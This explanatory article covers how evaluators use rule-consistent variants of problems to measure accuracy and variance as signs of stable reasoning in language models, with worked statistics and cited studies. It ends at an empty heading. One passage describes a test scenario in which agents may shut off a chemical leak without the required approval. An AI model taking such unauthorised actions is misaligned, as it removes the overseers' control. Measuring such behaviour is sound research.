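# Accuracy and variance across rule-consistent variants as a measure of stable reasoning in AI models

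## What are rule-consistent variants, and why give a model several of them?

To test the reasoning of an AI model, usually a large language model, evaluators often give it several versions of one problem. These rule-consistent variants differ in their names, numbers or wording, but the same method solves them all. The evaluators record how often the model is right and how much its results vary across the variants. They usually interpret high accuracy with little variation as a sign of stable reasoning.

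A grade-school word problem shows how the versions come about. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took a question about fog from GSM8K, a much-used public collection of such problems, and replaced its particulars with slots. Lightly reworded, it reads:

> A {weather} moves in from the sea over {city}. It covers {d} miles every {t} minutes, and the city stretches {y} miles from the shore to its far edge. How many minutes does the {weather} take to cover the whole city?

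| Slot | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| weather | fog bank, marine layer, coastal mist |
| city | Harborview, Lakewood, Riverton |
| t | whole numbers from 2 to 71 |
| d | whole numbers from 2 to 13 |
| y | d × s, where s is a whole number from 1 to 12 |

A program fills the slots. The number s never appears in the question; it is there so that the answer, s × t minutes, always comes out whole. Without that condition the program could produce a 30-mile city and a mist that covers 4 miles in 33 minutes, and the answer would be 247.5. Two of the 90,720 questions that the slots allow are:

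- A coastal mist covers every 4 miles of Harborview in 33 minutes, and the city is 28 miles across. Answer: 7 × 33 = 231 minutes.
- A marine layer covers every 5 miles of Lakewood in 12 minutes, and the city is 30 miles across. Answer: 6 × 12 = 72 minutes.

The text with its slots is a *template*. The *rule* is the solution procedure that the problem tests, which here is to divide the width of the city by d and then multiply by t. Each filled-in question is a *rule-consistent variant*, or variant for short. Its surface details have changed, and its correct answer may have too, but the same rule still solves it. All the variants of one rule make up a *family*.

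Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, define the same thing formally for programming problems. A template T has n parameters, each with a set of allowed values V₁, …, Vₙ, and a constraint C that rules out bad combinations. The family, their "neighbourhood", is then

N(T) = { T(v₁, …, vₙ) : each vᵢ is in Vᵢ, and C(v₁, …, vₙ) holds }.

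In the fog problem, C requires y to be one of the first twelve multiples of d.

An evaluator with many templates can draw one variant from each to make a complete test, called a *parallel set*. A second draw gives another test of the same rules with different details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used 100 templates to make 50 parallel sets.

### Kinds of variant

The fog variants have new names or numbers. Changing only a name leaves the answer at 231, but new numbers usually change it, so the template needs a formula that calculates the correct answer each time. Programming templates need more than a formula. For example, one template by Honarvar and colleagues asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, and each choice of positions comes with its own generated tests of the model's code.

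Other variants, such as a paraphrase or translation of the fog question, have **new wording and the same answer**. For these, an evaluator can also measure *output agreement*, which is how often the model gives the same answer across the versions, whether right or wrong. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) measures it as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. A model that answers 229.5 to every phrasing of the Harborview question has perfect output agreement.

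In the remaining kind, the variants are **new instances of a hidden rule**, one the prompt never states. The best-known source is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. A generator program makes variants by keeping the transformation fixed and changing the grids. The generators in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also discard any sample whose examples leave the transformation ambiguous.

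That precaution matters because, when the rule is hidden, a variant can easily follow the programmer's rule but not the one a solver could reasonably infer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of an ARC puzzle in which every grid is three cells wide, each row holds one gray cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the row. RE-ARC, a widely used generator from 2024, also makes wider grids for this puzzle. It divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region containing the odd cell. This fits all the original examples, but nothing in them would lead a solver to think of regions, so a failure on such a grid is weak evidence that the solver missed the original rule.

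### What one question leaves open

A model that answers 231 to the Harborview question gets the same score however it reached that answer. It may have counted seven stretches of 33 minutes. It may have seen the question and its answer in its training text, which is a known risk with public collections. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) notes that this risk was the motive for GSM-Symbolic. Or the model may have used a procedure that works for some numbers and fails for others, and the evaluator happened to pick numbers for which it works.

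More variants help distinguish between these explanations. A memorised answer of 231 is wrong for the Lakewood variant. Rewording the question helps much less, because the memorised answer still fits. Luck also becomes a less likely explanation as correct answers accumulate. A model that can solve half of a family gets a single randomly drawn question right half the time, but gets five independently drawn questions all right only once in 32 tries. Further variants also help explain failures, since one wrong answer could come from a slip or a missing procedure.

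Honarvar and colleagues go further and argue that the variants of a template should be about equally hard, so a model that solves some and not others has a gap in its ability to generalise. They find it implausible that a model that truly reasons could sum the even numbers for many pairs of positions and then fail for positions 100 and 200. The argument is reasonable for their templates, but it depends on how the slots are set up. In the fog template, s equals 1 in one variant out of twelve. The city is then exactly d miles wide, and the answer is t, which the question already states. A model could get those variants right and most of the others wrong simply because those are easier.

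Recent results on grid puzzles show that testing a model with one question per rule can hide how inconsistently it applies the rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 ARC-style tasks with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. With only one grid per task, an evaluator would have seen roughly the same figure and could have assumed that the model had mastered about 63% of the rules. But it solved all ten grids in only 23.17% of tasks, and at least one in 93.21%. Faulty tasks probably explain little of the gap, because the researchers checked every task by hand, and for 68.88% of tasks at least one model solved all ten grids.

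*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a milder split for another system on the older ConceptARC puzzles, which have three test grids each. Of 160 tasks, the system solved 95 completely, 52 in part and 13 not at all. The paper argues that a correctly inferred rule should work on every grid, so it takes the partial successes as evidence that the system does not apply one transformation consistently. That interpretation is reasonable, but a system can also fail a grid by miscopying a cell after inferring the right rule.

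### Mean, variance and standard deviation

Suppose a model's results on five variants of the fog problem are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of results, 4/5 = 0.8. It estimates the *family accuracy* p, which is the probability that the model solves a randomly drawn variant of this family.

The *variance* measures how far the results lie from their mean, and is the average of their squared differences from it. The four right answers each differ from the mean of 0.8 by 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared, and the wrong answer differs by 0.8, which gives 0.64. The variance is therefore (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 0.4, and has the advantage of being in the same units as the results. Many statistics programs divide by four instead of five, to correct for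 having estimated the mean from the same data. With so few results, this raises the variance noticeably, to 0.20.

Variance measures only how much the results differ from one another. It is 0 whether all five answers are right or all five are wrong, so it has to be read together with the mean.

### Repeating a prompt and changing it

A model's results can also differ when nothing in the question has changed. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. The software can either always take the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, or draw one at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

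Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same prompt, which is called *run-to-run noise*. Kim and colleagues put the Harborview question repeatedly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Of the first seven attempts they print, three gave the correct answer, 231, and four gave 229.5. All four wrong attempts correctly worked out that the mist needs 8.25 minutes per mile, but then multiplied 8.25 by 28 incorrectly. Two of the three correct attempts avoided decimals by counting seven stretches of 33 minutes. The model used the right rule every time, and whether it got the arithmetic right depended largely on how it set up the calculation.

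Repeating this question shows how unreliable the model is on it, but not how typical the question is. Kim and colleagues chose it as an example of frequent failure. They estimate that the model fails on only about 0.18% of questions across the whole fog template if it answers each one four times and the majority answer counts. Estimating this failure rate requires changing the prompt.

Differences between variants are easily confused with differences between repeated attempts at the same variant. If an evaluator samples one answer to each of five variants and one answer is wrong, the cause may be the numbers in that variant or random sampling, which could have produced an error on any of them. Several attempts at every variant would separate the two causes. Greedy decoding, which Mirzadeh and colleagues used, needs fewer runs but does not remove the noise entirely. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which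 covers 120 combinations of model, prompting strategy and task with 30 runs of each, found that results still varied at temperature zero.

### Where the method came from

Software engineers developed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is hard to check. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check whether the output changes as predicted. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language software with a toolkit named CheckList. Its *invariance tests* make a change that should not affect the output and count how often the output changes anyway. Swapping place names in tweets to airlines changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment classifier in 20.8% of the tests. Invariance tests are easier to create because they need no answer key, but a classifier that labels every tweet "neutral"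 would pass them all. CheckList therefore also includes tests with known answers, many of them built from fill-in templates.

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to puzzles with hidden rules. They wanted to measure "inferential coherence", meaning that a model able to make an inference in one case makes it in all relevant cases. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the 400 ARC training puzzles five times, and it solved 83 of them at least once. They then used RE-ARC to generate 100 new test examples for each of those 83 puzzles. GPT-4o got fewer than a tenth of the new examples right on 57.8% of the 83 puzzles. It reached 60% or more on only eight, all of which involved simple operations such as mirroring or recolouring.

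They concluded that the model lacked coherence. The numbers are poor, but two features of the design make them look worse than they should. A puzzle qualified if GPT-4o solved it in one of five tries, so the success rate on some puzzles may have been low before anyone changed a grid. *ARC-GEN* (2025) also notes that RE-ARC loosens the constraints of the original puzzles to get more variety. This can lower accuracy a lot. When Beger and colleagues took programs that 2026 models had written to capture the original rules and ran them on RE-ARC's grids, accuracy dropped to roughly 3%.

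GPT-4o's results are out of date, but the question behind the 2024 study is still relevant. The leading proprietary models that Beger and colleagues tested solve 84–89% of the same 400 puzzles in the standard format. Beger and colleagues picked 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed five different tests of the rule, including writing it as a program and repairing a faulty example. They then made ten new versions of the tests for each puzzle, with grids similar to the originals. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the new versions on average and failed at least one on 15 of the 20 puzzles. It is unknown how many of those failures came from the new versions and how many from run-to-run noise, because OpenAI's interface does not let users set the temperature for this model when it reasons.

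## How are accuracy and spread turned into a stability score?

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on ten families of five variants each. Model A solves three of the five variants in every family. Model B solves all five in six families and none in the other four. Both models solve 30 of the 50 variants, a mean accuracy of 60%. Most other scores in use differ widely between the two models, with some favouring A and others favouring B.

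The table below applies the common scores to both models. In it, p is family accuracy, estimated by the share of a family's five variants that the model solves. It is 0.6 in all of A's families and either 1 or 0 in B's. For the drop, we assume that the evaluator made each family's variants from an original question, and that A solves eight of the ten originals while B solves only the six from its families where p is 1. For output agreement, we assume that all variants in a family have the same correct answer, as paraphrases do.

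| Score | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | average of p over the families | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation across parallel sets | score each set, then take the standard deviation of those scores | 0 to 49 points | 0 points |
| Within-family variance | variance of the five results in each family, averaged over the families | 0.24 | 0 |
| Drop from the original | accuracy on the originals minus mean accuracy on the variants | 20 points | 0 points |
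| Strict score | share of families with p = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Solved at least once | share of families with p > 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Output agreement | share of answers equal to the family's most common answer, averaged over the families | 60% | 68% to 100% |

### Mean accuracy and two kinds of spread

Mean accuracy gives the same credit for every correct answer, whichever family it comes from. It can be calculated in two ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) averages over the wordings of each question and then over the questions. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) pools all the variants. Both methods give the same result when every family has the same number of variants. But if a model solves all nine variants of one family and fails the only variant of another, pooling gives 90% and averaging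 by family gives 50%.

The standard deviation across parallel sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues used for their 50 sets, measures how much a model's total score varies from set to set. In the example, the 50 variants are divided into five sets. Model B scores 60% on every set however the evaluator arranges the variants, so its standard deviation is zero. Model A's standard deviation depends on which sets its errors fall in. If its two failures in every family fall in the last two sets, the five sets score 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and the standard deviation is 49 percentage points. If the failures are spread evenly, every set scores 60% and the standard deviation is zero. A random arrangement typically gives around 15 points.

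A small standard deviation across sets can therefore mean that a model treats all variants of a rule alike, or that its errors on different rules cancel out. Faghih and colleagues showed that equal accuracy can hide differences on individual questions. They gave Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, several wordings of each question in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's majority result across the wordings was correct exactly as often as its answer to the original wording, but the two differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. The rest must have been split equally between questions where only the majority result was correct and questions where only the original answer was correct.

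Within-family variance avoids the cancelling because the evaluator calculates it before combining families. It is lowest when the model gets the same result on every variant of a rule, right or wrong. Several published scores are this variance on a different scale:

- Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, define *paraphrastic consistency* as the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of a problem. This is the average of p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 minus twice the within-family variance. Model A gets 0.52 and B gets 1.
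- Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of one task. Applied to variants, it equals 1 minus four times the variance, so A gets 0.04 and B gets 1.
- Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, takes the standard deviation for each question across three wordings, averages it over the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm. One extra point on this scale means half the average standard deviation. Model A would get 1.03, and B's score would be infinite.

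The same results give Model A a score of 0.52, which looks middling, or 0.04, which looks very poor, depending on the measure. Srikanth and colleagues point out that accuracy sets a lower limit on their score. At 60% accuracy that limit is 0.52, so Model A is as inconsistent as a model with that accuracy can be.

### The drop from the original question

The drop compares a model's accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on new versions of them. A model scores well if it is equally accurate on both, so the drop is mainly a check for memorised questions. It does not measure spread. A model that fails two in five questions at random, whether originals or variants, has no drop on average.

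Some evaluators report the drop in percentage points, as Zhou and colleagues do, while others divide it by the original accuracy, as in *GSM-Plus* (2024). Model A's fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 points, or 25%. The choice can change which model looks more stable. In the *GSM-Plus* results, which are now dated, GPT-4 fell from 93.25% to 85.58% and LLaMA-2-7B from 13.42% to 8.12%. GPT-4 lost more points (7.7 against 5.3), but LLaMA-2-7B lost a far larger share of its original accuracy (39.5% against 8.2%) because that accuracy was so low. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1, so a model's score doesn't rise if it does better on the paraphrases.

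Mistakes in the variants' answer key also inflate the drop, because they lower accuracy on the variants but not on the originals. Zhou and colleagues found wrong answers in the key for roughly 8% of their GSM8K variants and 17% of their variants of MATH, a harder collection. They report that removing the faulty variants changed the drops only modestly.

A single drop can also combine losses with gains, so Zhou and colleagues sort the families by whether the model solved the original. A family is a *new error* if the model solved the original but failed at least one variant. If the model failed the original, the family is a *shared error* if the model also failed at least one variant, and a *recovered error* if it solved at least one. A family can be both shared and recovered. Model A has eight new errors, plus two families that are both shared and recovered. Model B has four shared errors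 and no others. These counts separate the two models much more clearly than their drops of 20 points and zero.

### Strict scores and "solved at least once"

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) calculates two scores for templates made from competition problems, with up to five variants each. The *loose* score is the mean accuracy. The *strict* score gives credit for a family only if every variant is solved, so one wrong answer lowers the score as much as five. Models A and B would both get 60% on the loose score, but on the strict score A would get 0% and B would get 60%.

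Because the models sample their answers, Yao and colleagues collect several responses to each variant. They then run many rounds of a lottery. In each round they draw one stored response at random for each of a problem's K variants, and set c₁ to 1 if the response drawn for the first variant is correct and to 0 otherwise, and so on up to c_K. The scores for the problem are

loose = average over rounds of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

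strict = average over rounds of c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K.

The product is 1 only if every drawn response is correct. Suppose a model solves each of five variants in 90% of its responses. Its loose score is 0.9, but its strict score is about 0.9⁵, or 0.59, even though all five variants are equally hard for it. The strict score is lowered by run-to-run noise as well as by differences between variants. Yao and colleagues also report a standard deviation beside each score. They calculate it by redrawing responses to the same variants, so it reflects run-to-run noise and doesn't measure spread across variants.

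The size of the decline depends on which score is used. For the six models with 7 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues report an average relative decline of 47.9% in the strict score from the original AMC23 competition problems to the variants. The loose scores in the same table give an average decline of about 15%. This is the fairer measure of how much harder the new numbers made the problems, because the strict figure compares success on one question with success on up to five. The strict score would fall somewhat even if the variants were no harder than the originals.

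The most lenient score is the share of families that a model solves at least once. Faghih and colleagues call this *maximum capability* and treat it as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows. They call the difference between it and the strict score the *reliability gap*, which is 100 points for A and zero for B. When every answer is marked either right or wrong, this gap is the share of families with both right and wrong answers.

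One correct answer in a family of variants is weak evidence of knowledge when guessing is easy. A model that guesses at random between two options gets at least one of five variants right in 31 out of 32 families on average. A lucky guess is much less likely on open questions with numerical answers, so a single correct answer is better evidence of knowledge there.

### Output agreement

Output agreement needs no answer key, so it can be computed for questions whose answers nobody has checked. It appears in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* as *Reasoning Consistency*, with the formula in the table above. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use the same formula for *Paraphrase Consistency*, with greedy decoding and a chosen number k of paraphrases. They call its average over a dataset *Semantic Stability*.

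Agreement cannot fall below 1/k, because the most common answer always occurs at least once. With five variants, an agreement of 20% means that no two answers match. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) instead uses the share of all pairs of answers that match, which can fall to zero. This pairwise score is lower when only some answers match. Model A answers three of five variants correctly, so its agreement is 60% by the first method. Its pairwise score is 30%, or 40% if its two wrong answers are the same.

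Model B's output agreement depends on whether its wrong answers vary. If it gives five different wrong answers in each of its four failed families, its average agreement by the first method is 68%. If it repeats one wrong answer throughout each failed family, the average is 100%. Within-family variance is zero in both cases, so output agreement adds information about the failures, but the version of B that repeats its wrong answers scores as high as a model that gets everything right.

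Flouro and Chadwick used several wordings to ask a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which planet is largest, both before and after they removed about a third of its parameters. The full model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its agreement was 0.20. The reduced model's agreement was higher, at 0.60, because it gave the same wrong answer, the sun, six times. They conclude that agreement should never be reported without accuracy.

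### Similar names for different quantities

Papers often use similar names for quite different scores. Zhou and colleagues' *all-variants accuracy* is the mean accuracy over all variants, although the name suggests a stricter score that counts only the question families a model solves completely. Their figure of 81.12% for Llama-4-Maverick on variants of GSM8K questions therefore means that the model solved about 81% of the variants. The share of families it solved completely could be much lower.

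Srikanth and colleagues abbreviate their score as PC, and so do Flouro and Chadwick. Srikanth and colleagues' PC measures whether two results are equally correct, while Flouro and Chadwick's measures whether the answers are the same. The difference hardly matters on the tasks that Srikanth and colleagues chose, because those tasks have only two possible answers, so two wrong answers must be identical. On an open question, a model that gives ten different wrong answers to ten paraphrases gets 1 on Srikanth and colleagues' score and 0.1 on Flouro and Chadwick's.

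Other names hide whether the prompt changed at all. Honarvar and colleagues asked each programming question five times. For each family they report an *accuracy score*, which is the share of all responses that are correct, together with two scores that count questions:

- The *correctness-potential score* is the share of variants that the model solves in at least one of its repeated attempts.
- The *consistent-correctness score* is the share of variants that it solves in every attempt.

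Suppose Model A always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It then scores 60% on all three scores in every family. Its strict score is still zero, so 60% consistent correctness doesn't mean that the model has mastered 60% of the rules. Honarvar and colleagues recommend reading their scores together. High potential with low consistent correctness suggests that a model can solve most variants, but not reliably. If all three scores are equal and moderate, the model solves some variants every time and never solves the others.

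Two more scores cover only repeated attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k, the probability that k runs of one task all succeed, averaged over tasks. This is the strict score applied to runs instead of variants. G-Pass@k, from Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2025), also measures stability over several sampled attempts at a problem. Faghih and colleagues instead compare wordings, and they use deterministic decoding to keep out run-to-run noise. Despite its name, their *non-determinism rate* is the share of questions on which different wordings lead to different results.

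### Which model is more reliable?

A and B are equally risky for a single question from a randomly chosen family when nobody checks the answer, because each is wrong 40% of the time. Their risks differ once a user asks more than one question or can act on the errors.

An accounts department that applies one rule to hundreds of invoices would do better with Model B. Model B gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the department can tell which by checking a few invoices by hand. Model A makes errors in every batch, and the department would have to check every invoice to find them.

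A user who can ask the same question in five wordings would do better with A. In every family, A answers three of the five correctly, so a majority vote is always right. Voting leaves B at 60%. It also doesn't help with the invoices, because each has different numbers and so its own correct answer.

Researchers disagree about whether consistency in wrong answers should count in a model's favor. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. Honarvar and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work a model that is occasionally correct is more useful and less risky than one that is consistently incorrect, so they chose not to report a score for consistent failure. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because the first holds accuracy equal and the second compares a model that sometimes succeeds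 with one that never does. But the claim about lower risk is doubtful. A model that never succeeds is likely to fail the first spot check, while one that sometimes succeeds may pass it and later fail unchecked. Srikanth and colleagues leave the acceptable level of consistency to the practitioner and the use, which is the sensible default.

### Why report two numbers instead of one?

A and B have the same mean accuracy, so the mean alone cannot distinguish them, but variance means little without it. Reporting "60%, within-family variance 0.24" for A and "60%, within-family variance 0" for B conveys most of what the table shows.

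It is tempting to merge the two into a single score, such as the mean minus λ times the standard deviation, where λ is a weight that the evaluator chooses. Choi's results show what can go wrong. Choi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to restate each question and check its answer against a paraphrase. On mathematical questions, consistency improved from 1.924 to 2.316 on the logarithmic scale, which means that the average standard deviation across wordings fell from about 0.26 to 0.20. Accuracy fell too, from 73.8% to 68.5%. (The gain in consistency may be partly an artefact, because Choi had kept only questions on which this same model was inconsistent before training.)

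Whether the training appears to have helped depends on the weight λ. With λ = 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.61 to 0.58, but with λ = 1, it rises from 0.47 to 0.48. The switch from a fall to a rise happens at a weight of about 0.85, and the data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that. The combined score alone also doesn't show that the model became both steadier and less accurate.

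A score that subtracts λ times the standard deviation from mean accuracy can rank a model that solves nothing above one that solves some variants. With λ = 1, a model that solves 30% of the variants in every family has a standard deviation of 0.46 within each family, so it scores 0.30 − 0.46 = −0.16. A model that solves nothing has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so it scores 0.

Composite scores are still useful for a quick overview, provided that their parts are reported too. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights into one reliability score. They note that other uses may need different weights, and advise practitioners to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still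 get a high score.

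## What does the spread measure when each answer is only right or wrong?

When evaluators mark each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the spread within a single family of variants adds no information beyond accuracy. Across many families, it adds one number, which describes how unevenly the model's errors are distributed among them.

### One family

Suppose a model solves a randomly drawn variant of a family with probability p. Its result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the mean result is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that mean, and a wrong answer lies p below it. Squaring these differences and weighting them by how often each occurs gives

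variance = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

| Family accuracy p | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The variance is largest when the model solves half the variants and falls to zero when it solves all or none of them. Accuracy alone determines the variance, so a model that solves four of five fog variants has a variance of 0.16 whichever one it misses. But a variance of 0.09 doesn't determine the accuracy, which could be either 90% or 10%.

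When each answer is only right or wrong, the variance within a family depends only on accuracy, so low variance is not separate evidence of stable reasoning. If one model solves 90% of a family and another solves 70%, the first has the lower variance (0.09 against 0.21), but that gap follows entirely from the difference in accuracy. With partial credit, two models can have the same mean score and different variances. A model that earns half marks on every variant has a mean of 0.5 and no variance, while one that earns full marks on half the variants and none on the rest has the same mean and a variance of 0.25.

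### Many families

The score of a parallel set drawn from N families is the sum of its N results divided by N. If the results are independent of one another, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². This gives

variance of set scores = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N² = (average of p(1 − p)) / N.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) derives the same result for repeated runs of a fixed test. For Model A in the earlier example, with ten families at p = 0.6, this result gives a spread of √(0.24/10), or about 15 points, which is typical when its errors are arranged at random.

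The formula becomes more informative when mean accuracy appears in it. Let m be the mean of p over the families and V the variance of p between families. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p². The first of these is m and the second is m² + V, so

variance of set scores = [m(1 − m) − V] / N.

If all families are equally hard for the model, V is zero and the spread is as large as it can be at that accuracy. The spread shrinks as the families differ more in difficulty. Model B from the earlier example is the extreme case, with no spread.

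Three models with a mean accuracy of 90% on 100 families show the range:

| Family accuracies | Average of p(1 − p) | V | Standard deviation of set scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| 80 at 1 and 20 at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.2 points |
| 90 at 1 and 10 at 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 points |

All three models make ten errors per set on average. In the first row the errors can come from any family, and in the last row they always come from the same ten. An evaluator who prefers the smallest spread would choose the last model, which fails every time on ten rules. They would also prefer the second model to the first, although its answers on 20 of the rules are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

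The *intraclass correlation*, V divided by m(1 − m), expresses the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0, 0.44 and 1 for the three models. A value of 0 means that two results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and a value of 1 means that the results within each family are all correct or all incorrect.

The formula assumes that results within a set are independent. This assumption is reasonable when a program fills each template separately, as with GSM-Symbolic. It fails when one change affects the whole set, because many answers may then be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, a model with p = 0.9 in every family would solve all 100 questions in nine sets out of ten and none in the tenth, so the standard deviation would be 30 points instead of 3.

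*Measured or Real?* (2026) has a design that allows such shared effects. Each model answered 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a collection of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles, under each of 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, option order explained an estimated 46% of the variance in the 32 total scores, though the uncertainty interval ran from 10% to 75%. The p(1 − p) formula does not account for this kind of shared effect.

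When the results are independent, evaluators can estimate the spread more precisely from individual results than from set totals. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test in which each question had a 50% chance of success. The variance estimate calculated from the five totals had about 500 times the sampling variance of the estimate calculated question by question.

### Noise or a real difference between variants?

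The results 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 on five fog variants could come from two different models. One solves each variant in 80% of its attempts and happened to fail the third. The other always solves four of the variants and never solves the third. Both results have p = 0.8 and a variance of 0.16.

To separate the two, let q be the probability that the model solves one particular variant in a single attempt. Family accuracy p is the average of q over the variants, and the same algebra as before gives

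p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

If q is the model's chance of answering a given variant correctly, the average of q(1 − q) measures run-to-run noise, and the variance of q measures the true difference between variants. The two add up to a total variance of 0.16 for both models. That variance is all noise for the model that slips at random, and all true difference between variants for the model that cannot solve the third variant.

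With one attempt per variant, the results depend only on the sum of the two terms, so no calculation can tell these models apart. With ten attempts per variant, the first model would solve each variant about eight times, while the second would solve four variants all ten times and never solve the third variant. Greedy decoding pushes q towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the noise term.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, derive the full split for a test with many questions. Applied to families, it divides the total variance m(1 − m) into three parts:

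- the variance of p between families
- the variance of q between variants of the same family, averaged over families
- the run-to-run noise q(1 − q), averaged over all variants.

Separating noise from real differences doesn't take many repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Two or three runs on half of the problems were enough to predict the intraclass correlation (how alike repeated runs of one problem are) on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. The calculation is the same for repeated runs of one variant.

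### Subtracting the noise

Even ten attempts per variant leave some noise in the measured success rates. If q is 0.8 for all five variants, one may score 9 out of 10 and another 6. The variance of the measured rates is therefore larger than the variance of q, and evaluators have to subtract the excess.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, do this for moral decisions by AI agents. Because their scenarios have no single correct answer, they record whether the model takes a particular action, such as shutting off a chemical leak without the required approval. Each trial still gives a 1 or a 0, so the mathematics is the same. For every scenario, they wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times.

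At each level, with K paraphrases and n trials of each, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Calculate the rate r for each paraphrase and the mean rate r̄. The observed variance is s² = (sum of (r − r̄)²) / (K − 1).
2. Calculate the variance that chance alone would produce if all paraphrases had the same true rate, which is r̄(1 − r̄)/n.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and replace any negative result with zero.

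Suppose a model solves five fog variants 9, 7, 8, 10 and 6 times in ten attempts each. The mean rate is 0.8 and the observed variance is 0.10/4 = 0.025. Chance accounts for 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016, which leaves 0.009 for true differences between variants. Removing the chance variance lowers the standard deviation from about 16 percentage points to about 9.

This method subtracts slightly too much when the variants differ, because r̄(1 − r̄) then includes some of the difference as well as the noise. With 100 trials, the estimate is only about 1% too low. With ten trials, it is about 10% too low, and it is better to calculate the noise separately for each variant and average it, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues do for programming problems. They average r(1 − r) × n/(n − 1) across the variants and divide the result by n before subtracting it.

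Libert and colleagues found differences much too large to be due to chance. For eight of the nine models, the highest and lowest rates among the five paraphrases were more than 50 percentage points apart in at least one scenario and level. The largest gap was 99 points. With 100 trials, the standard error of a single rate is at most 5 points.

The split also matters for Libert and colleagues' separate "decisiveness" score, which is 1 minus four times r̄(1 − r̄), averaged over the severity levels. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. They conclude that the same prompt produced opposite decisions about half the time. But r̄ is an average over five paraphrases, so a low score could also come from a model that always acts on some paraphrases and never on others. That model would make the same decision every time it saw the same prompt.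 The variance between paraphrases distinguishes these cases.

### How much of the variance is noise?

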